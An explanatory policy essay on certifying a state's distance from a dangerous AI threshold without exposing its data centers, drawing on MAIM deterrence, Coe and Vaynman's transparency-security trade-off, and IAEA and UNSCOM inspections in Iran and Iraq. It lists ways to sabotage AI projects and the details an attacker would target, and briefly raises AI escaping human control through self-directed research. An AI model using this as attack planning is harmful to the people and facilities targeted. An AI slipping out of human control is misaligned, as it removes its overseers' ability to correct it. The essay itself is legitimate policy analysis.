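# Third-party certification of how close an AI program is to a threshold, without exposing it to attack

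## Why a state would want its distance from a threshold certified

Third-party certification of AI progress is a proposed way for a state to show a rival that its AI program is not close to some dangerous level, without showing the rival the program itself. The proposal addresses a situation in which one state expects another to build AI powerful enough to settle their rivalry for good, and considers preventive sabotage, meaning a cyber, covert or military attack to stop the program first. The other state may be nowhere near that point and would like its rival to believe so. Opening its data centers and records could help convince the rival, but would also reveal where the power comes in, how the operators cool the chips and who has access, which the rival could use to plan an attack.

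In the proposed arrangement, a certifier (a person, an international body or even a machine) sees the evidence and issues only a coarse claim, such as yes, no or a broad band. It withholds targetable detail, meaning any information that would help an attacker. The claim concerns a threshold, an agreed level of computing power or capability that a rival state would consider dangerous to cross. The certified state opens its program to the certifier, and the relying state is the rival that needs reassurance and might otherwise strike. Technical papers call the two states the prover and, often, the verifier, though the second term is a little confusing because the relying state never sees the evidence.

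### The threat of sabotage

The best-known version of the worry is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and modeled on nuclear deterrence. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten every rival of the state that built it, because that state could use it to acquire weapons that upset the nuclear balance or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project first, by extorting insiders, launching cyberattacks on cooling systems or, at the extreme, firing missiles. Burying a large enough data center for protection would add years to the project and push its cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A state that expects such sabotage holds back from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues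 think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They also think that keeping the standoff stable requires measures such as transparency into data centers. The threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections, which help them tell a destabilizing project from a data center that serves ordinary consumers.

The standoff works only if states can see how far along their rivals are, and critics doubt that they can. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the things easiest to watch (computing power, chips, data centers) are unreliable proxies for progress, because better algorithms, new architectures or more efficient use of data may matter just as much. Washington might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service for a dash to superintelligence, or it might miss a powerful new architecture.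 Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, because a program advances in small steps and no single step obviously justifies an attack.

These critics' arguments against MAIM also explain why a state would want a certificate. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is close to the threshold can wait or strike, and Arnold fears that each side will decide to strike first because it knows the other faces the same choice. Credible evidence of distance makes waiting less frightening, and negotiating over a certificate at least forces the two governments to define the threshold in writing. But the objection also applies to certificates. If computing power is a poor guide to how close a program is, even a flawless certificate of computing power will be a poor guide.

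Not every state would want its distance from a threshold certified. Wildeford and Delaney sketch an opposite policy, in which the United States would harden its program, promise massive retaliation and deliberately make it hard for a rival to judge how far along the program is or where to hit it. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear red lines. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a leader who expects a lasting monopoly from its lead has no reason to give warning. The state most likely to want a certificate is therefore one that knows it is below the threshold and fears a rival's misjudgment more than it values surprise.

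### Enough access to catch cheating, too little to help an attack

Arms control faced this difficulty long before AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their arms, even when limits would save both sides a lot of money, because access that proves compliance also reveals what an attacker could use. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

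Their model has two states. One can secretly invest in arms. The other watches, and can respond with war, limited strikes or arms of its own. They can also strike a bargain in which the watched state refrains and the watching state pays for this with concessions. The bargain holds only if secret cheating does not pay, which gives a condition:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right side is what the cheater stands to gain. A round of secret investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth W to the cheater, while being caught and punished is worth V. The left side is what cheating puts at risk. S is the value the bargain creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming and fighting, and it is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward. The cheater forfeits this reward if the investment succeeds (the model assumes that a new weapon does not stay secret)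 or if the investment fails and monitoring detects it, which happens with probability τ. The discount factor δ, a little below 1, reduces the value of anything that comes a round later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is roughly 1, k = 1, W − V = 30 and S = 5. If a round of cheating has a 10 percent chance of success, the condition requires monitoring to catch at least a third of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance of success rises to 15 percent, the required rate nearly doubles, to about 65 percent. This is a problem for AI, where the fear is that a program could make a decade of progress in a year.

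Coe and Vaynman call this minimum rate of detection the transparency requirement. Their security requirement is that the watching state must not learn so much from its access that it would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. Where spying alone does not meet the transparency requirement, an agreement is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements. If none does, the two states keep arming, or fight, even though both would gain from a deal.

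The distance between the floor and the ceiling depends on the weapon and on what is near it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so states could monitor them through spies and newspapers, without inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and Britain did not want anyone to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A large data center resembles both. Its owner can hardly hide the building or the power lines, but the same chips can train a frightening model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to look inside to tell which, and there they could also see the data center's weak points.

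Coe and Vaynman also show that if access taught the watching state nothing useful in a war, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if cheating promised a decisive weapon. With good enough monitoring, the watching state is no worse off militarily if the deal breaks down than if there had been no deal, and both sides save the cost of racing while it lasts. This is the theoretical case for a certifier, and they name a third-party monitor as one way to limit what access reveals, provided it discloses only whether the state complies. They warn that the relying state may doubt the monitor would report cheating it found, and that the certified state may fear its rival's spies have infiltrated the monitor.

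The hopeful result should be applied to AI with some caution. It assumes that the watching state can secure restraint by offering concessions, and it is not obvious what concession would match the lasting monopoly that Daley's leader hopes for. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as arming.

Cold War negotiators softened the trade-off at least once without a third party. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles, many of them on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. The United States at first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The two sides eventually agreed to narrower inspections. American negotiators devised a sensor for a missile plant that supported, in effect, only a coarse claim about whether a missile leaving the gate was of the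 banned type. It revealed no technical details of the permitted missiles.

### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban talks show how negotiators bargained over the trade-off. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the standard American figure in the early 1960s was 20 inspections a year, intended to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy put the request at eight to ten, against a Soviet offer of two or three. By March 1963 the Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Kennedy of a "deadlock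 based upon the question of number" (excerpted in the State Department's *267. Editorial Note*).

Macmillan thought that five inspections might settle the matter, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work, but they could not. At the Moscow talks that summer, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew even his offer of two or three, as the State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not the underground tests that would have required inspectors.

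Daley reads both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, and the arithmetic supports him. If 20 visits would have covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors, there were about a hundred such tremors a year. Seven visits chosen at random would have covered 7 percent of them, and three visits 3 percent. Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, so the real odds were better, but it is hard to see how seismology alone could make seven visits acceptable and three unacceptable.

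In 1961, according to Time's chronology, Moscow publicly said the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies". Kennedy offered precautions to keep inspectors from looking around on their way to a site. But Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, that the inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." No such precaution could have addressed that concern. British ministers had a similar worry in the 1930s. A state that certifies that it is far below an AI threshold may likewise reveal a weakness it would rather hide, even if the certificate doesn't disclose where its facilities are.

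### What a certificate could cover

The size of a training run is the easiest quantity to establish. It is the total number of arithmetic operations, which can be estimated from the number of chips used, their speed and how long they ran. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests, so limiting the size of runs also tends to limit performance. In Daley's reference case, the United States and China would each declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. A claim about run size doesn't cover progress that needs no bigger run. Arnold's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised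 American officials in January 2025. R1 had cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms.

A claim about the share of computing power spent on AI research would address a different fear, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. They give the example of 10,000 copies of one capable model, each working at 100 times human pace. Because the model would already exist, the danger could begin without a record-breaking training run. A certificate that no more than, say, a tenth of a state's computing power goes to AI research would bear on this directly. But the computing power used for research could still grow as the state's total grew, and the share doesn't measure how good the research is. The certifier would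 also have to know the total and trust somebody's account of which work counts as research.

Measured capability comes closest to what the relying state cares about. The certifier tests a model and reports that it falls below an agreed level. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and call current assessments of its capabilities imprecise and often inaccurate. A test result also covers only the model that the certified state hands over, and that state may already be training a stronger one.

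### What it has to keep back

The methods of attack that Hendrycks and colleagues describe double as a guide to what a certifier must not reveal.

| Targetable detail | What an attacker could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Sites and their layout | Aim a missile or send an agent to the right hall |
| Power and cooling links | Stop the work without touching a chip |
| Software flaws | Get in through staff phones or messaging, or disrupt the programs that deal with faulty chips |
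| Key staff | Watch, recruit or extort them |
| Access to training data and model files | Corrupt them quietly, or steal the model |
| Timing of training runs | Strike when the loss is greatest |

Their account doesn't include timing, but timing follows from it, since an attacker who wants to stop a project before it finishes needs to know when it will finish. Location may be the least secret item in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find large data centers. But a satellite image doesn't show which of several similar buildings holds the run that matters, or how close that run is to finishing.

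The outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nobody interferes, which makes quiet sabotage hard to detect. A state whose model turned out badly after certification might never learn whether it had been unlucky or whether the certifier had leaked information that helped a saboteur.

### Four technical terms

Because human inspectors remember what they see, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect in their place and report only a verdict. Other designs rely on cryptography and special chip features, and four terms recur in descriptions of them.

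A commitment is a short code that fixes the content of a hidden record. To make one, a data center's operator runs a log and a random number through a mathematical function and hands over only the resulting code. The random number stops anyone from guessing the log's contents. If the operator later reveals the log and the number, the certifier can recompute the code and detect a change to even one character.

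An attestation is a statement that a chip produces about its own state or the software it is running. The chip signs the statement with a secret key stored inside it, so the statement is only as trustworthy as the protection of that key, and the manufacturer is usually involved in that protection.

A secure enclave is a part of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. The certifier's program could run there on the certified state's records and release only the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 chip already has such features, which companies use to keep their data private.

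A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Together with a commitment, it could show that the total in a hidden log is below a limit without revealing the total, but it cannot show that the log is accurate.

### A sample certificate

Designs are easier to compare if they all have to support the same claim. A plain one would read:

> In the last 90 days no declared site ran training above X operations.

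A declared site is one that the certified state has listed for the certifier, though not necessarily for the relying state. The claim does not cover sites that the state never listed. X is the threshold. "Training" has to include the later rounds in which developers refine a model, or an operator could move much of the work into those rounds. A run split between two sites has to count as one run. So does a run that spans two certificate periods, because otherwise an operator could start late in one period, finish early in the next and stay under X in both.

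The 90-day interval between certificates also matters. If X is 10^26 operations, the cluster of 10,000 chips from the earlier example could not reach it in 90 days, but a cluster of 100,000 such chips could do so in about 29. A run that started on the larger cluster the day after the certifier signed could therefore cross the threshold two months before the next certificate was due. A relying state facing a cluster of that size would want certificates at least monthly, or a lower X.

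## Nuclear safeguards and the attacks on inspected sites in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an inspectorate linked to the United Nations, already does for nuclear material roughly what a certifier would have to do for AI. Its inspectors check that states that have renounced nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. The inspectors see plant layouts and stock records, but mostly give other governments only their conclusions. In 2024, the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). Iran is the hardest test of this arrangement because in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that the agency had been inspecting.

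### From a declaration to a conclusion

Each state signs an agreement with the IAEA that sets out the safeguards rules. Iran's has been in force since 1974, and the IAEA published it as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). Iran must first declare its facilities, giving the location, purpose, capacity and general layout of each, and the route that nuclear material takes through the equipment. An attacker would want most of this information. The agreement offers some protection by limiting the IAEA to requesting the minimum it needs and by letting Iran keep its most sensitive drawings in the country, where inspectors can read them.

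Iran then divides its plants into accounting zones and reports each change in a zone's stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred. It also tells the agency about planned operations, especially when it will next measure its stock. Suppose a zone starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships out 150. The books should show 550. If the measured stock is 547, the agency records 3 kilograms as "material unaccounted for", along with the margin of error, since the gap could come from imprecise scales or from theft.

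Inspectors check the accounts on site. Iran sees each inspector's name and nationality in advance and can reject any of them, though the agency's Board of Governors may take up repeated refusals. On routine visits, inspectors have access only to agreed points in a plant and to its records. They usually give a day to a week's notice, and Iranian officials may accompany them. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

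The agreement also limits how much the agency may inspect. The ceiling for a reactor is 50 person-days a year. For a plant that handles uranium enriched above 5 percent, it is 30√E person-days or 450, whichever is higher, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The Associated Press (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, gives Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 percent as 440.9 kilograms. If one plant held all of it, E would be about 159 and the formula would give 378 person-days, so the ceiling would be 450. The test ban negotiators, who disagreed over whether to allow three inspections or seven, never found a comparable rule for setting the number.

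IAEA analysts in Vienna work out every technically plausible way a state could obtain material for a bomb. For example, a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor could divert uranium from the plant, secretly make it into targets, irradiate them in the reactor and extract plutonium at a hidden site (IAEA, 2014). The agency tries to detect each of these steps. Its analysts do not judge whether the state intends to take them, and they do not examine how it would turn the material into a weapon.

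The agency gives Iran detailed results for each zone. Other governments receive little more than a yearly sentence about most states, and that sentence has two main versions. The weaker version covers only the material the state declared, while the stronger one, which the agency calls the broader conclusion, says that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use. The EU has counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation for it. A state must accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, to receive the broader conclusion. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

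### What stays with the agency's staff

Under Article 5 of Iran's safeguards agreement, the IAEA may not pass what it learns from inspections to any state, organization or person. It may share the information with staff who need it for their work and with its Board, a body of 35 states, but only as far as the agency's task requires. The IAEA's model for such agreements contains the same rule. Neither text lists what the Board needs to know. The agency may publish even a summary of a state's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the state agrees.

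Iran described further rules for agency staff in a long complaint, which the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (IAEA, 2021). Staff must keep secrets even after they leave. Under rules that the Board endorsed in 1997, a state can ask the agency to classify a document as confidential, and only that state can agree to its release. The Additional Protocol also provides for managed access, which lets the host of an inspection cover or withhold what is irrelevant to the question asked.

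Taken together, the agreement and these rules treat the main kinds of detail as follows.

| Detail | What the staff receive | What can go further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sites | Name, address and location of each declared facility | A list of facilities, which the agency may publish |
| Layout | General plan, main equipment and route of the material | What the Board needs; Iran objects that reports have described construction and operation |
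| Stocks | Every batch, by weight and enrichment | Totals; Iran objects that reports have given them to the gram |
| Timing | Planned operations, especially stock measurements | What the Board needs |
| Inspection data | Samples, measurements and surveillance records | The conclusion, and discrepancies that the Board needs to know about |

The agency discloses the least about states that nobody suspects. When the Board is worried about a state, the director general writes the Board a long report on it, so the agency discloses more detail about that state just as an attack becomes more likely.

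The reports also have many readers. Iran complained in 2021 that the agency distributed them through a website with more than 1,000 users from all its member states, although the agreement mentions only the Board. Israel is a member of the agency and the United States sits on the Board, so both states that attacked Iran received the reports.

### The strikes and the end of inspections

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) came out on May 31, 2025, after the agency's Board asked in November 2024 for a full account of Iran's unexplained nuclear activities. The agency found that Iran had never credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three sites that had been part of an organized secret program until the early 2000s. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, there was clear evidence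 of violations but no evidence of a current illicit program. Iran accused the agency of relying on "fabricated documents" from its adversaries, Iran International reported. In its official reply, which the IAEA circulated, Iran also said that its enrichment to 60 percent was legal and that inspectors were fully monitoring it.

On June 12 the Board found Iran in breach of its agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for that day to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had just declared. The United States joined the strikes on June 22. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

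By the end of June, the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2025). On July 2, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran's foreign minister and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement in Cairo on September 9 on how to resume cooperation, but the IAEA (2025) did not publish the text. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites that autumn, but never to the bombed ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the agency's Board demanded full compliance in a resolution on November 20, with China, Niger and Russia voting against and 12 members abstaining.

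In a letter of February 2, 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and attacks, Newsday reported. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28. Nuclear facilities were also hit in that war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

Grossi told the Board in November 2026 that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, a goal it restated in February (IAEA, 2026), but inspectors had not verified Iran's stock for about 17 months. Murphy reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador answered that blaming Iran for the lost inspections reversed cause and effect,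 according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul* reported that by the end of the month Tehran was demanding that the agency condemn the strikes before inspectors could return.

### Did the agency leak?

Iran has been making this accusation for two decades. In 2005 it asked the agency to bear in mind the threat of armed attack when writing reports, and complained that Western media always obtained the reports before the Board met. In September 2026 it went further and told the Board that past breaches had exposed information that helped saboteurs attack inspected facilities, according to *إيران* (2026) by Al-Alam, an Iranian state broadcaster. That November the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Mohammad Eslami, accused Grossi personally of passing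 information to Iran's enemies, according to Anadolu Agency's *İran*.

The evidence for leaks to the press is good. The Associated Press quoted from a confidential report on November 13, 2026, the day the agency circulated it to member states. Two days later Iran's foreign ministry called such leaks "structural and intentional", in the words of Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). But any member government with access to a report could have leaked it, so a leak is weak evidence against the agency's staff.

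The evidence that the agency passed inspection files to an attacker is much weaker. Iran's September 2026 statement, as Al-Alam reported it, did not identify any facility, document or official. The 2021 complaint singled out one former senior official and included a request for an investigation, but it did not link any disclosure to an attack.

Iranian state media made a more specific allegation in June 2025, claiming that documents obtained from Israel showed the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Iran's agreement does not require it to hand over a list of scientists. Names are more likely to come up when inspectors investigate past weapons work and ask for interviews. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh's name became public that way in 2007, when the UN Security Council put him on a sanctions list and noted that the agency had asked to interview him. He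 was assassinated in 2020. His killers may not have relied on the list, and Israeli intelligence may well have known about him already, but the case shows how an ordinary request from inspectors can point to a key member of staff without anyone breaking a confidentiality rule.

The agency published Iran's 2021 complaint without a rebuttal, and it has also accused Iran of breaching the agency's secrecy. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), the agency obtained conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired the agency's highly confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. A state that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers, which makes the inspection less useful to everyone else.

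This episode also makes Iran's fears somewhat more plausible. If Iran could get the agency's papers, Israeli or American intelligence might have done so too, without help from Grossi or anyone else in charge. Coe and Vaynman's worry about spies infiltrating a monitor applies even when the monitor is honest. The United States has openly offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, and Iran cited the offer in a letter asking the agency to protect confidentiality.

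### Did its findings serve as a justification?

On the first day of Israel's attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had begun taking steps to turn it into weapons.

The agency's measurements can be used to estimate roughly how many bombs Iran's stock could yield. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, as enough that it can't rule out a bomb. At 60 percent enrichment, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by that measure. Grossi has also said that the stock could yield as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one. The stock figure alone, without sites or layouts, let other governments work out how close Iran was to the threshold.

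The agency did not make the claim about turning the uranium into weapons. It had reported in May that it had found no evidence of a current weapons program, and Grossi said days after the attack that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

The Board's finding came one day before the attack and probably made it easier to justify, but the finding is unlikely to have caused the attack. Netanyahu said he gave the order to destroy the program in November 2024, more than six months before the Board voted.

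### Were the sites already known?

Israel and the United States did not need a leak from the International Atomic Energy Agency to find Iran's main enrichment sites. An Iranian exile group publicly revealed the site at Natanz in 2002. The American, British and French leaders, drawing on their own intelligence, announced the underground plant at Fordow in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told the agency about it.

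But an attacker needs more than a location. Satellite images don't show which underground hall holds the centrifuges, whereas Iran has to tell the agency about the layout of each plant. It is not publicly known whether the attackers had such details or, if so, whether they got them from spies, the agency's reports or its files. The agency could not, however, have revealed the exact location of the new plant at Isfahan. In November 2026 it reported that it still did not know the location, or whether the plant held any nuclear material.

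### Why the conclusion did not prevent an attack

Before June 2025, inspections gave Iran's rivals a reason to wait. They knew roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had declared, and they could expect the agency to notice if a large amount went missing. But uranium enriched to 60 percent is only a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. The agency aims to detect diversion within a month, which does little to reassure a rival that thinks Iran could take that step in less time. The 90-day AI certificate in the earlier example has the same weakness.

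The agency also could not give Iran a clean certificate, because it had found violations and, without the Additional Protocol, had limited means of ruling out hidden sites. The attack therefore shows that an incomplete certificate, combined with a large and precisely measured stock of enriched uranium, can alarm a rival. It leaves open whether a clean certificate would protect a state that had earned one.

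Even a favorable certificate would have left out much of what Israel said it feared. The agency's analysis does not cover a state's intentions or the work of building a weapon. An AI certificate limited to computing power would likewise not cover any plan to use a model in war.

The Board can demand action from Iran and report it for failing to comply, but Iran's agreement does not oblige other states to refrain from attacking while inspections continue. Iran complained in September 2026 that the Board had not condemned the strikes. A state negotiating an AI certificate might therefore want its rival to promise restraint in return for access, as in the bargain Coe and Vaynman describe.

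After the attacks, the attackers knew less about the uranium they feared. Inspectors had previously been able to measure Iran's stock and put seals on it. By November 2026, Iran had still not told the agency what had happened to the material, and no inspector had returned to the bombed sites.

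## UN inspectors in Iraq and the limits on chemical weapons inspectors

The claim that the IAEA helped an attacker is based mostly on Iran's statements. There is much better evidence about the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched for Iraq's banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. American officials confirmed that the United States had used UNSCOM's access to eavesdrop on the forces protecting Saddam Hussein. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 limits inspectors much more tightly, but its strictest rules were written for a kind of inspection that no state is publicly known to have requested.

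### Borrowed staff and a leased spy plane

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM in the cease-fire resolution that followed the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range over 150 kilometers. In return, the Council would lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports. The IAEA took the lead on nuclear weapons. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, recalled in *Yale-UN Oral History* (2000) that he had expected a quick technical job. Within a month or two he had concluded that Iraq was lying.

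UNSCOM's inspectors could visit any site, declared or not, and Iraq had no say in choosing them. But the commission had few resources of its own. Governments lent it much of its staff, Ekeus told Scoblic and Rice (2000) in *Shifting Priorities*. It leased a U-2 reconnaissance plane from the United States, with an American pilot who was formally under UN command. Germany and later Chile ran its helicopters, and foreign intelligence services suggested where to look.

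Each expert signed a contract promising to report only to Ekeus. Governments that wanted information had to ask him, and he sometimes gave them inspection reports with sensitive details, such as the names of Iraq's foreign suppliers, removed. Ekeus believed most experts kept their promise, but could not rule out that some had broken it.

The intrusive approach worked fairly well. A UN review panel reported in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (Amorim, 1999) that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and had supervised or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, filled and unfilled. UNSCOM had also uncovered a biological weapons program whose full extent Iraq had concealed until 1995.

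### What the United States confirmed

The inspectors came to believe that the units hiding Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened in to find the weapons would also learn how to find Saddam. Ekeus said he had warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997.

By then, inspectors were already eavesdropping on Iraqi communications. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that Scott Ritter, an American inspector, had asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners, and that Ekeus approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and delivered the recordings by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The intercepts included warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were on their way. Decoding took too long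 for the inspectors to act on the intercepts, but the inspectors did learn from them how Iraq hid things.

In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and replaced the portable scanners with automated equipment, which sent the intercepts by satellite to the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service. Washington let only two people at UNSCOM see the results: Ekeus's successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, and Butler's American deputy. They received partial transcripts.

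American officials confirmed all this in January 1999. They also said that the United States had kept other material for itself, including some that might help destabilize Saddam's government. They considered this a bonus that was consistent with UNSCOM's mandate.

The UN's denial is weak evidence. Secretary-General Kofi Annan's spokesman said on January 6 that there was no evidence for the allegations, only rumors (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999). According to a Boston Globe report reposted by the Global Policy Forum, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had telephoned Annan that morning and "read him the riot act". American officials began confirming the eavesdropping the next day.

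### What remains disputed

Ritter and the American government disagree about the takeover. Ritter said that the United States had pushed Britain and Israel out and then given UNSCOM nothing (Lynch, 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*). American officials said that portable scanners had become too dangerous for the inspectors to carry, and that they had cut off only Ritter. Butler denied handing any UN function to the Americans.

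UNSCOM could not determine what Washington withheld, because it never had the full intercepts. Some of its staff were suspicious enough that American officials arranged for them to inspect the raw material at the agency's headquarters. The problem predated the takeover. In September 1996, when the operation was supposedly still the UN's own, Ekeus complained in a memo to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had run three collection missions and had not seen the data. Gellman quoted the memo in *UNSCOM colluded with US*.

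A more serious allegation followed in March 1999, when the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office, and had used them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this differed from the operation Washington had admitted, because UNSCOM did not know about it and it had nothing to do with banned weapons. The Post relied on unnamed American officials. The White House declined to comment directly, and Annan, Butler and Ekeus all said they had known of no such operation.

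Ekeus later said that if it had happened, it was "stupid beyond belief". The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* reports that by 2002 he was blunter, and told a reporter that the United States had wanted to learn where Saddam was hiding. But he was unclear about which incidents had happened during his tenure and which during Butler's.

### From inspection files to bombing targets

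UNSCOM's staff left Iraq on December 16, 1998, after Butler reported that Iraq was not meeting its obligations. American and British forces began bombing that evening and continued for four days. The defense analyst William Arkin obtained the list of 100 targets. In Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, he sorted them by purpose:

| Purpose of the targets | Number |
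| --- | --- |
| Saddam's government, including palaces, secret police and guards | 49 |
| Air defenses | 35 |
| Chemical, biological and missile sites | 13 |
| Republican Guard bases in the south | 3 |

Arkin wrote that the folders UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. The bombers hit individual barracks and the office of Saddam's chief of staff. UNSCOM had monitored all the suspected missile plants on the list with cameras and had catalogued equipment there that Iraq could not replace, information that would be very useful to an attacker.

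This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that inspection helped an attacker, but it is not conclusive. Arkin spoke to almost a dozen officers and analysts but did not name them. Earlier that month, Lynch wrote that it was unclear whether the eavesdropping had guided the choice of targets. The United States also had its own satellites and had bombed some of the same places in 1991. A White House spokesman told CBS News, in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used in efforts to change the Iraqi regime. That denial does not quite cover the choice of bombing targets.

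The American commander had insisted on bombing only sites his staff could identify with high certainty. According to Arkin, that ruled out the suspected chemical and biological production sites, because nobody could identify them with enough certainty. So the sites inspectors had documented thoroughly were easier to bomb than the ones Iraq had hidden. A state that expects this has a reason to cooperate less with inspectors.

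### The end of the commission

UNSCOM never went back to Iraq. Russia called for its abolition, Butler announced that he would leave in June 1999, and in December the Security Council replaced it with a new body. The spying reports were not solely to blame. Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, months before the reports appeared, and France, Russia and China already wanted sanctions lifted. Ekeus attributed the failure entirely to the loss of unity in the Council. But the reports gave Iraq's defenders a good argument, and Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* said the reports might have fatally damaged the commission's credibility.

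To address what had gone wrong, the UN review panel recommended that the UN employ more of the inspectors directly and buy its monitoring equipment independently. It also said that governments should give intelligence to inspectors but not receive it from them, and that nobody should use the monitoring system for any other purpose. These rules are sensible, but Ekeus's contracts had already forbidden inspectors to report to their governments.

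### How a challenge inspection would work

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most of its inspections are routine visits to declared sites. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, declared or not. Gade (2013), a former OPCW inspector, considers this provision the most significant part of the convention.

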